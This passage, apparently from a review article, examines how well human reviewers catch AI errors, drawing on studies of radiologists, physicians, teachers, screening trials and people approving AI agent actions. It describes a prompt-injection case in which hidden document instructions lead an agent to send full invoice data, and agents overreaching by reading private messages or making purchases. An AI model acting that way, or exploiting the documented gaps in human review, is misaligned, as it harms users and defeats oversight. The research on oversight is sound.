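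Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, explains mathematically why a model's own errors may be harder to catch. Let b be the chance that the model makes an error on a given case, and t the chance that the reviewer misses it. Then

share of cases with a missed error = average b × average t + covariance of b and t

The covariance is positive if the cases that are hard for the model are also hard for the reviewer. Suppose half the bank's cases are easy and half are hard. The model errs on 2% of the easy cases and 18% of the hard ones, while the clerk misses 20% of errors in easy cases and 80% in hard ones. If the bank seeds errors evenly across both groups, it will measure a catch rate of 50%. But 90% of the model's real errors are in the hard cases, so the clerk catches only 26% of all real errors.

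Ghanem proposes measuring how far a reviewer shares the model's blind spots by dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the model's own errors by the reviewer's miss rate on independently seeded ones. The ratio is 1 if the reviewer and the model fail independently, and about 1.5 in the bank example. Mahmud's figures give a ratio of about 3, but his seeded bugs were also simpler than the model's own, so the ratio doesn't show that his reviewers shared the blind spots of the model that wrote the code.

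A test is also less informative if people know they are taking it. Forensic laboratories regularly give examiners test cases with known answers, and *Blind testing in firearms* notes that examiners' accuracy may be inflated when they know they are being tested. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center instead submits test cases that mimic real ones.

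Tests can also be too easy. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, report that firearms examiners usually have error rates of 1% or less on tests from one company, whose president has acknowledged commercial pressure to make the tests easier. In a 2023 test, none of the bullets that examiners compared with the reference bullet came from the same gun. On the three difficult comparisons, 19% of answers wrongly declared a match, and almost half were "inconclusive". Leaving out the inconclusive answers raises the error rate to 37%. A bank measuring its clerks' error rates must likewise decide whether to count refunds that a clerk passes to her manager instead of approving or refusing. It should report these cases separately.

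A single catch rate can also hide which kinds of error a reviewer tends to miss. Lijo's AI reviewer caught 89% of figures that belonged to another company, but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds of error. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), AI systems looked for 100 errors planted in research papers and struggled most with omissions, such as measures the researchers had not reported. The article suggests using the miss rate for each type of error to estimate how many real ones remain. For example, if a reviewer catches 40% of planted omissions and finds 12 real ones, there were probably about 30 real ones in total, so about 18 remain. This works only if the planted omissions are as hard to find as the real ones.

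Small tests give imprecise estimates of a reviewer's catch rate. A reviewer who catches 8 of 10 seeded errors could have a true catch rate from 44% to 97%, using a 95% confidence interval. If she catches 80 of 100, the range is 71% to 87%.

### Second reviews, later outcomes and complaints

An organisation can estimate a clerk's catch rate without using artificial errors by asking a second expert to judge a random sample of the clerk's real cases. If the expert finds 20 wrong proposals and the clerk had refused 12 of them, the estimated catch rate is 60%. The sample must include cases that the clerk approved, since those contain the errors the clerk missed. Errors that neither person notices don't enter the calculation, so the estimate will be too high if both find the same cases difficult.

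The second expert should not see the first decision or the model's answer. Scurich and Albright argue that a second examiner who knows the first examiner's conclusion tends to reinforce errors and gives a false impression of confirmation.

Later events can show which approved outputs were wrong. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record what kind of human review each AI-generated output received, any defects, and whether people found them during review, between review and use, or during use. If reviewers find 40 defects and another 10 appear later, the catch rate seems to be 80%, but if 30 more are never found, the true rate is 50%. Serious defects may also take months to appear, and by then the company may be using a different model. This method reveals little about false alarms because nobody sees what would have happened if the reviewer had approved a rejected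 output.

Complaints are easy to count but give a biased measure of a reviewer's errors. A customer whose refund the clerk wrongly refused has a reason to complain, while one who received money by mistake may keep quiet. The bank would therefore hear about some of the clerk's false alarms but few of her missed errors. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* adds that people may not know how to object or may fear the consequences. It also recommends testing whether people can use the complaints procedure and whether someone new re-examines the case.

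### Why agreement is weak evidence

Rising agreement between a reviewer and a model may mean that the model is improving or that the reviewer has stopped checking, though organisations sometimes treat agreement as a sign that both are doing well. Suppose each answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time and they make mistakes independently. They will agree on 82% of questions, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. A reviewer who copies the model will agree with it on all of them.

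In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants answered 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's two leading answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right, but there was no statistically significant gain on questions it got wrong. When the model was wrong, participants adopted its answer more than half the time, so their agreement was weak evidence that the answer was correct.

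Accuracy can be similarly misleading. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models how well people tell good advice from bad separately from how readily they accept advice in general. A person who is less accurate than the AI can improve her results just by accepting more of its advice, without getting better at detecting its mistakes.

Comparing reviewers who see the model's answer with reviewers who don't is more informative. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) made this comparison for court cases in which the defendant had not responded. The study counted the wrong AI recommendations that people followed in cases unassisted reviewers had decided correctly, and separately counted the correct recommendations that helped people avoid a mistake. Reviewers followed some wrong recommendations but caught most of the AI's errors.

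### Indicators proposed in 2026

Ghanem proposes signs that human review is real, each of which an organisation can check from records or tests. He does not test them on reviewers in his paper.

| Indicator | What to compare | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate on seeded errors | The reviewer's results over time, including on tests without AI help | A low or falling rate |
| Review time | The time spent, the time a competent reviewer needs, and the time available | Approvals faster than anyone could read the case, or a growing queue |
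| Override rate | The model's separately measured error rate | Far fewer overrides than errors |
| Independent judgement | The reviewer's view before seeing the model's answer, and the answer itself | No record of an earlier view, or almost no disagreement |

The override rate sets a ceiling on the catch rate. If the model is wrong in 10% of cases and the reviewer overrides only 3%, she caught at most 30% of the errors. But an override rate of 10% would not show that she caught them all, since some of the decisions she overrode may have been correct. The organisation must also measure the error rate independently, because if it counted only the errors that reviewers report, every reviewer would appear to have caught them all.

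A reviewer who never overrides the machine may have seen too few cases to encounter an error. If the machine is wrong 1% of the time, a reviewer with 50 cases has about a 60% chance of seeing no errors. Ghanem's claim that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't reviewing can therefore be misleading when the number of cases is small.

Short review times can show that reviewers are approving files without reading them in full. If a file takes four minutes to read and the median approval takes 20 seconds, at least half of the approvals were made without a full reading. Longer times don't prove that reviewers read the files, because a clerk can leave a file open for four minutes without reading it.

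In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues propose similar tests for companies whose AI agents do much of their research. One measures the share of seeded flaws, such as a code change with a hidden security hole, that get past both automated monitors and human reviewers. Another measures how often senior staff override deliberately flawed proposals on decisions reserved for people, such as whether to release a model. A third measures the total time taken to flag, review and fix a problem. They warn that the seeded tests probably overstate real detection, because people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. Researchers have tested some of these companies' automated monitors by seeding failures, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the human reviewers who handle what the monitors flag.

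## Evidence from doctors and teachers

Researchers test how well experts handle AI advice by giving them cases with an agreed answer and varying the advice they see. Most of these experiments report how accurate the final decisions were, and few report how many of the AI's errors the experts caught. What the results show therefore depends heavily on the comparison group, which may have had no AI advice, correct AI advice, or the same advice under a colleague's name.

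### Radiologists and an AI that beat most of them

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. For each patient, they estimated the probability of various abnormalities and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The researchers separately varied whether the radiologists saw predictions from CheXpert, an AI system trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays, and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, such as laboratory results and notes from the doctor who ordered the X-ray. CheXpert uses only the image, so the history gave radiologists information that the AI lacked.

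Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers had five experienced chest specialists assess every patient and used their average opinion as the standard.

CheXpert matched this standard better than 78% of the radiologists did. Given one patient with an abnormality and one without, it ranked them correctly about 85% of the time. Combining its predictions with a radiologist's own reading in the best possible way would have raised this to 88%. But seeing the predictions did not make radiologists more accurate on average, and it slowed them down by about 4%. Seeing the clinical history, however, brought their estimates 4% closer to the standard.

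When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, the gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%. Their accuracy improved when the AI rated an abnormality as very unlikely, and it fell when the AI's prediction was uncertain. It also fell in cases where the radiologist, reading alone, had been confident that nothing was wrong. These gains and losses roughly cancelled out, and 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI than without it.

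### Two mistakes in weighing the evidence

Extra information should not make someone less accurate on average if she interprets it correctly, because she can always give it no weight. To find out what the radiologists were doing wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted this equation to their estimates:

log odds with AI = b × E + d × log odds without AI

The odds are the probability that the abnormality is present divided by the probability that it is absent. E measures the strength of the evidence in the AI's prediction. It is the logarithm of how many times more likely that prediction is for a patient with the abnormality than for one without it. For someone who reasons perfectly, b and d are both 1, and E takes account of what she has already seen in the image.

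The radiologists' first mistake was to give the AI too little weight. The best-fitting value of b was 0.26, compared with 0.88 for d. The researchers call this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias. It wastes useful information but does no harm on its own, because radiologists still adjust their estimates in the right direction, only by too little.

The radiologists' second mistake was to treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. This can do harm. Suppose an abnormality is present in 20% of patients. A radiologist sees a shadow and puts the probability at 50%, then the AI reports 30%. Since 30% is higher than the usual 20%, she treats the prediction as a second sign of disease and raises her estimate to about 53%, using the weights above. But the AI's prediction reflects the same shadow. If it usually gives 60% to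 X-rays that look this suspicious, then 30% is reassuring, and she should have lowered her estimate.

The radiologists' estimates fit this pattern. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates on average, but the researchers calculated that a perfect reasoner would have lowered them. A radiologist who made this mistake would update in the wrong direction in 22.5% of cases, and in those cases the AI's prediction made the real radiologists less accurate.

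### Why the researchers would split the cases

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should decide each case, given the AI's prediction. They compared the AI alone, a radiologist alone, and a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. They counted both the cost of wrong decisions and about $10 per radiologist reading.

When the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, radiologists did better with its prediction than without it, but the AI alone did better still. When the AI was unsure, radiologists did best without it. Having a radiologist work with the AI was therefore rarely the best choice. For airspace opacity, one of the two abnormalities, the best policy when a missed diagnosis was very costly sent about half the cases to the AI and half to a radiologist, who usually would not see the AI's prediction. Decisions under this policy were better than those of unassisted radiologists,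 and it saved about $4.90 per patient. If a missed diagnosis cost less than about $100, the AI would decide almost every case.

Under the policy, no one would review the cases the AI decides before those decisions took effect. The researchers calculated the policy's benefits from the experiment and did not try it in a hospital, where radiologists might read differently if they knew they were getting only the cases the AI found difficult. The calculation also treats one abnormality at a time, while a real patient may have several. The case for dividing the work between the AI and radiologists also depends on radiologists making the two mistakes. If they learned to combine the evidence correctly, the best policy would give many more cases to radiologists working with the AI.

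CheXpert dates from 2019 and gives only a list of probabilities. The researchers leave open whether their conclusion holds for generative AI, which can explain its answer and respond to questions.

### Physicians who received wrong advice

In a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, 44 physicians diagnosed six fictitious patients in 75 minutes with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received ChatGPT's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the patients.

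*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, while those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

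According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), the main score gave physicians points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, their final choice, and sensible next steps. A physician could lose points even with a correct final diagnosis, so the score does not measure the share of patients diagnosed correctly.

Both groups had AI advice, so the trial shows how much worse physicians do when some of the advice is wrong, but not how they would have done without AI. If they would have scored 73% unaided, the flawed advice did no harm overall and the error-free advice added 12 points. If they would have scored 85%, the error-free advice added nothing and the flawed advice lowered their scores by 12 points.

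The averages also include three patients for whom both groups received sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those patients, the physicians given flawed advice still chose the right diagnosis about 62% of the time for the other three, since the average of 90.5% and 62% is about 76%.

But 62% would not be their catch rate, because some participants never saw the advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. Physicians who never opened the advice could not be misled by it, but they didn't catch an error either. The trial also gives no false alarm rate.

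The trial had 22 physicians in each group and used made-up patients, so it cannot give a precise estimate for hospitals. But its results make it hard to argue that a short course in AI is enough protection. The section on why reviewers miss errors covers a larger 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, which tested whether warning cues help.

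### Teachers and harsh grades

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) separated the effect of the AI label from the effect of the advice. They showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise with a grade of 5 out of 10. They told some teachers that a colleague had given the grade and others that an AI system had. In the harsh version, four of the student's five answers were right, so a fair grade was 8. In the lenient version, only one was right, so a fair grade was 2. The teachers received a list of which answers were right and wrong, then gave their own grade.

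The researchers measured how far each teacher's grade was from the fair grade. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points away.

| | Grade labelled as a colleague's | Grade labelled as AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh (fair grade 8) | 1.38 points from fair | 1.58 points from fair |
| Lenient (fair grade 2) | 1.93 points from fair | 1.81 points from fair |

For harsh grades, the researchers estimate the effect of the AI label at 0.30 points, or 22% of the distance under the colleague's label, after adjusting for differences between the teachers, such as their subject, county and experience. The unadjusted averages in the table differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. For lenient grades, the label made no statistically significant difference, but the estimate is imprecise, and the effect could be as large as about half a point in either direction.

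Goulas and colleagues explain the result by how teachers saw the grader. After grading, teachers rated its ability, intentions, fairness and responsibility, and how well they understood its reasons. In the harsh version, perceived ability accounted statistically for about 73% of the label's effect and perceived responsibility for about 47%. These are separate estimates, and they overlap. On this account, teachers see strictness from a machine as a sign of competence, so they let it stand. They don't see a machine's generosity that way, and they correct it as readily as they would a colleague's.

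Teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both versions, though the gap was smaller when the grade was harsh. The smaller gap could explain why teachers deferred to the AI more over harsh grades than over lenient ones, but it does not obviously explain why they deferred to the AI more than to a colleague they considered more able. Teachers also gave the ratings after choosing a grade, so some may have adjusted their ratings to fit that choice. The researchers call this evidence suggestive.

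The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. The differences between these groups and other teachers are uncertain, but they don't support the idea that people who know technology well make better reviewers.

The label matters less than how much of the error teachers left uncorrected. They had a list of the right and wrong answers, but the same table shows that between 46% and 64% of the 3-point error remained on average, whoever had supposedly made it. Many teachers may have started from the suggested 5 and adjusted too little. But no group graded the exercise without a suggested grade, so part of the remaining error could come from how these teachers normally grade. A later experiment, registered as *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, includes a group with no AI suggestion and varies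 whether the suggestion is right.

No student's grade depended on the result, and each teacher saw only one exercise. Real grading is less clear-cut, and a tired teacher with thirty essays may defer more to the AI. But she may also know her students and trust her own judgement more.

### Screening that improved with AI

Much larger trials have found that doctors do better with AI. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to either ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read every examination, or AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software assigned each examination to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them.

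AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, 29% more than the 5.0 found by ordinary screening. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) adds that women called back for further tests after AI-supported screening were also more likely to have cancer than those called back after ordinary screening.

Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, so a better test than the number found is whether fewer cancers come to light between screening rounds. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, the trial's final report from 2026, found 1.55 of these interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93. The difference could be due to chance. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with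 a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, and the researchers had decided in advance to accept anything below 1.20. They can therefore conclude that AI support did not make interval cancers much more common, but not that it made them rarer.

Screening with AI caught 80.5% of the cancers found at screening or in the interval afterwards, compared with 73.8% without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers, 75 compared with 89, which suggests that at least some of the extra cancers found at screening were dangerous. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many women received treatment they didn't need.

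Other screening studies have had similar results. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, cites two non-randomised studies in which AI support raised cancer detection by 17% and 18%. Lehnen and colleagues report that in ScreenTrustCAD, another study that used software as the third reader, three readers also did better than the conventional arrangement. But according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, MASAI is the only randomised trial to have shown higher detection, and it tested one AI system in one country.

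Doctors have also done better with AI in colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the live video and the doctor can check them immediately. Sánchez describes a trial with 685 patients in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. Most of the extra adenomas were small. In a second trial, with 1,058 patients, the figures were 29.1% with the software and 20.3% without it. Neither trial measured whether fewer patients later developed cancer, and another study, discussed in a later section, suggests that doctors' unaided skill may decline.

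These trials measure how many cancers or adenomas people found with AI, not how many of the AI's mistakes they caught. A radiologist in MASAI might have improved because the software pointed out cancers she would have missed, while still accepting most of its errors. MASAI also tested a whole procedure, so its results cannot separate the benefit of marking the images from that of sending riskier examinations to two people.

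### Counting the answers that changed

Two studies of pathologists, who examine tissue samples, come closer to measuring review itself because they counted the answers that changed. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without an AI system. Of 5,264 diagnoses made with the AI, 477 were right when the same pathologist's unaided diagnosis was wrong. Another 32 were wrong when the unaided diagnosis was right, and in 12 of those the pathologist had adopted the AI's error.

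In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25% of a sample. They made 560 estimates with AI advice and switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these switches and abandoned a right answer in 38, so switching added nine errors overall.

Experts in both studies sometimes followed the AI. In the lung study, the advice that changed their minds was nearly always right, so a low rate of harmful switches may reflect a good model more than a careful reviewer. Experts adopted only 12 AI errors in 5,264 diagnoses, but calculating the share of errors they caught would also require the total number the AI made.

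### Better than the person, or better than both?

The claim that experts and AI "do better together" may mean that they do better than the expert alone, or better than either one alone. A hospital that will always employ a radiologist may care only about the first comparison. The second matters more for human review before decisions take effect, because it shows whether the reviewer improves on the AI's results.

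*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The shortfall was moderate, about 0.23 standard deviations, and was concentrated in tasks where people made decisions. The combination did relatively better in tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image. It also tended to beat both people and AI alone when people were the more accurate of the two, whereas adding a person to a more accurate AI tended to lower performance.

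This agrees with the earlier arithmetic of review, in which a reviewer has to become increasingly selective as the model improves. But the experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and mostly tested systems that are now old. They also varied widely, so the average does not predict the result of any particular arrangement.

Later trials with language models have followed a similar pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some physicians access to GPT-4 and others only conventional resources. According to Sánchez, physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

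More recent trials have found that physicians do better with AI than without it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly unaided and 82.6% with a language model. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, from the same year, that compared using AI as a first opinion with using it as a second opinion. Both improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but physicians working with the AI were still not clearly better than the AI alone.

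Sánchez concludes that AI helps doctors with well-defined detection tasks but not with open-ended diagnosis. His only evidence on open-ended diagnosis is the GPT-4 trial, and these later results suggest that he draws the contrast too sharply. MASAI cannot show whether doctors using AI do better than the AI alone, which is a harder test, because no group of women had their images read only by software.

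### Do experts trust AI too little or too much?

The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, while the physicians and teachers seem to have given it too much. Part of this conflict comes from how the researchers set up their comparisons.

| Who took part | Comparison group | Errors in the advice | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 227 radiologists | Readings without AI predictions | The AI's own | The average effect of seeing the predictions |
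| 44 physicians | Physicians with error-free advice | Inserted for three of six patients | The effect of wrong advice compared with right advice |
| 1,339 teachers | Teachers told that a colleague gave the grade | Every grade 3 points wrong | The effect of the AI label |

Only the radiology experiment compared people with an ideal decision-maker who gives the AI exactly the weight it deserves. The physician trial has no such benchmark, and even an ideal physician would have done worse in the group with flawed advice. Suppose ChatGPT is normally right nine times in ten and a physician is right seven times in ten. She would be sensible to follow its advice unless she had a strong reason not to, but her score would fall if researchers secretly corrupted half of its answers. The trial shows that wrong advice is dangerous, but it cannot show that the physicians trusted ChatGPT more than its usual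 accuracy justified.

The teachers had less excuse, because they could easily work out the fair grade from the list of right and wrong answers. But the experiment compares trust in an AI with trust in a colleague. Someone could defer to an AI more than to a colleague about harsh grades and still give AI too little weight in general.

The same person can give an AI's advice too little weight and still be misled by it. In a study by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists adjusted their assessments only about a quarter as much as the AI's evidence seemed to justify, and in some cases they adjusted them in the wrong direction. Radiologists are also susceptible to automation bias. Sánchez cites mammography experiments in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer.

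The remaining differences probably have more to do with the task than with the profession. The radiologists received only a probability, alongside an image they had trained for years to read. ChatGPT gave the physicians written recommendations, which can make a wrong diagnosis sound well argued. The teachers saw a grade already in place, and leaving it alone took no effort. These explanations are plausible, but none of the three experiments varied only the form of the advice.

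Deference in an experiment may not carry over to a clinic. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that physicians in a real-world trial were copying a chatbot's assessments into their notes. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. This counts against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show what the physicians did when the chatbot was wrong.

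The 46 physicians in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* were too sceptical of a model's correct answers when they saw no supporting source, and too trusting of its wrong answers when they did. On questions where their unaided answer differed from the model's, physicians who did not judge that a cited source supported the model's answer adopted only 34% of its correct answers but resisted 92% of its wrong ones. When they judged that a source did support the answer, they adopted 77% of the correct answers and resisted only 35% of the wrong ones. The researchers did not assign supporting sources at random, so the wrong answers that had one may also have been harder to recognise.

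## Evidence from people approving the actions of AI agents

Someone who supervises an AI agent may have to judge dozens of actions in an afternoon, nearly all of them harmless, while trying to get their own work done, whereas a doctor who checks an AI's diagnosis makes a single judgement about a patient. Most of the evidence on how well people supervise agents comes from software development.

### What a permission prompt shows

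In its manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. It shows her the proposed command and waits for her to allow or refuse it. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), she can also ask for an explanation of some commands and their risks, or refuse and suggest a safer alternative. The handbook recommends asking five questions before approving a command: which files, account or machine it touches, whether its target is exact or a broad pattern, whether she can undo it, whether it could reveal a password, and whether the agent could first get the same information without changing anything. If she spent a minute on each prompt, a hundred prompts would take an hour and forty minutes.

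Approval prompts often lack the information users need to judge an action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Prompts like this contributed to the problem in 31 of the 290 incident reports that paper analysed. In 80 of the reports, users had let actions through automatically.

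### Prompts and plans

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (early 2026) reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%. Agents may have been proposing safer actions, or users may have been paying less attention. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

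Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, according to Anthropic. Some of the plan rejections are probably changes of mind or requests for more detail, and nobody has counted how many of the rejected plans were wrong. But the difference makes it unlikely that users approve whatever appears on the screen. Users can compare a plan with what they wanted, whereas a single command may mean little to them.

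### One dangerous command in a session

To find out how many harmful actions people stop, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text was different, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic then gave the same commands to Claude Code's automated reviewer.

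The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and the automated reviewer stopped 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, and the other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

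If either the testers or the automated reviewer could block a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. The automated reviewer alone would have stopped all but six of those, while the testers alone would have missed 800.

The testers also rarely caught the commands that the automated reviewer missed. They stopped six of the 116 commands it wrongly allowed, but would have stopped about 16 if the two had made their mistakes independently. This suggests that the commands the reviewer missed were also harder for people to recognise. Combining the two could work better in practice if people saw only a few doubtful actions and read them more carefully.

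Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session stopped it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who saw it after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people rather than tracking one person as they tire. Anthropic does not say how it chose when the command appeared. If testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach their fiftieth prompt, that would explain part of the decline.

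### How far the result applies to real work

The low catch rate has a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 16%, based on more than a thousand testers, so chance alone cannot explain it. The setting is a bigger source of doubt, because the testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own files at risk. Some may have assumed that nothing there could do real damage. A developer has a much stronger reason to stop a command that would delete her own project, so the catch rate in ordinary work could be higher.

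It could also be lower, because the commands were blatant and real mistakes often look like sensible problem-solving. In an incident Anthropic describes, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing system, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Such a command looks dangerous only to a reviewer who knows whose job it is, which the user might know but a hired tester would not.

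The experiment has no published false alarm rate for either the testers or the automated reviewer. But the automated reviewer probably didn't outperform the testers just by blocking everything, since an earlier version blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff.

Anthropic sells the automated reviewer that outperformed people in this experiment, and it published the result when announcing that the reviewer would become the default for many customers. It could have chosen commands that its own model recognises easily, which would inflate the 89%. But that would not explain why people approved 86% of commands that were clearly dangerous. The experiment is good evidence that people clicking through prompts in an unfamiliar project miss most of the dangerous commands. It is much weaker evidence about an engineer who stops to examine one risky change, and Anthropic still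 advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Independent tests with clearer prompts

No independent group appears to have repeated this experiment, but two other studies from 2026 found much higher catch rates under different conditions.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond them, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. The prompts described every action in plain language. People who decided on each action separately blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions.

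Reducing the number of prompts did not help. In a second group, a model cleared eight harmless actions and sent the other ten to people, including all seven that went too far. People in this group blocked 53.9% of the actions that went too far. People in a third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved most of what reached them. They had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead.

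Some of these approvals were probably not mistakes. Of the people who approved each action separately, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Only 21% of them let it post publicly that they were travelling. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* also described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than anyone had asked.

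*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested what an approval prompt needs to show. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a document lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called "report.csv", which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

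Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions, using one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions stopped | Legitimate actions refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a log of every step | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
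| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The extra benefit of arranging it better is uncertain. The adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points, but the data are compatible with no benefit. When the violation depended on a link across several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with either of the two fullest displays.

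Better displays could still have large drawbacks where unsafe actions are rare. Suppose that 10 of an agent's 1,000 actions are unsafe and that the rates in the table still hold. A reviewer with the best display would stop about eight of the unsafe actions, compared with four or five using the short description. But she would also refuse about 140 legitimate actions instead of about 80, and spend roughly nine hours reviewing instead of four and a half.

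Catch rates in these experiments range from 13.6% to 75.8%, so no single figure describes how well people supervise agents. Anthropic's testers faced one harmful command in a long session, while at least a third of the actions in the other two studies were unsafe or unrequested. The participants, tasks and wording also differed, and none of the experiments isolated the effect of how common harmful actions were.

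### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real use of Claude Code in May and June 2026. It took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data, and had an AI model grade how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer.

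These real sessions are a useful complement to the experiment, but the comparison is observational. Users chose how to run Claude Code, and their choice may have depended on the work. If people preferred manual approval when working on live systems, more of the manual sessions would contain serious harm even if both kinds of review were equally good. Some users may also have given standing permission for certain commands, so a person did not necessarily approve each action in a manual session.

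Comparing only flagged sessions can also mislead, because the share with serious harm depends on how many other sessions are flagged. For example, there might be 10,000 manual and 10,000 automated sessions, with serious unrequested harm in 63 of each, all of which the safety systems flag. If those systems flag 1,000 manual sessions in total but 2,625 automated ones, the shares with serious harm will be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both kinds of review are equally safe. Anthropic did not publish how many sessions of each kind its systems flagged. Its figures fit the claim that the automated reviewer prevents more harm, but they also fit several other explanations.

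### Checking an agent's record of its work

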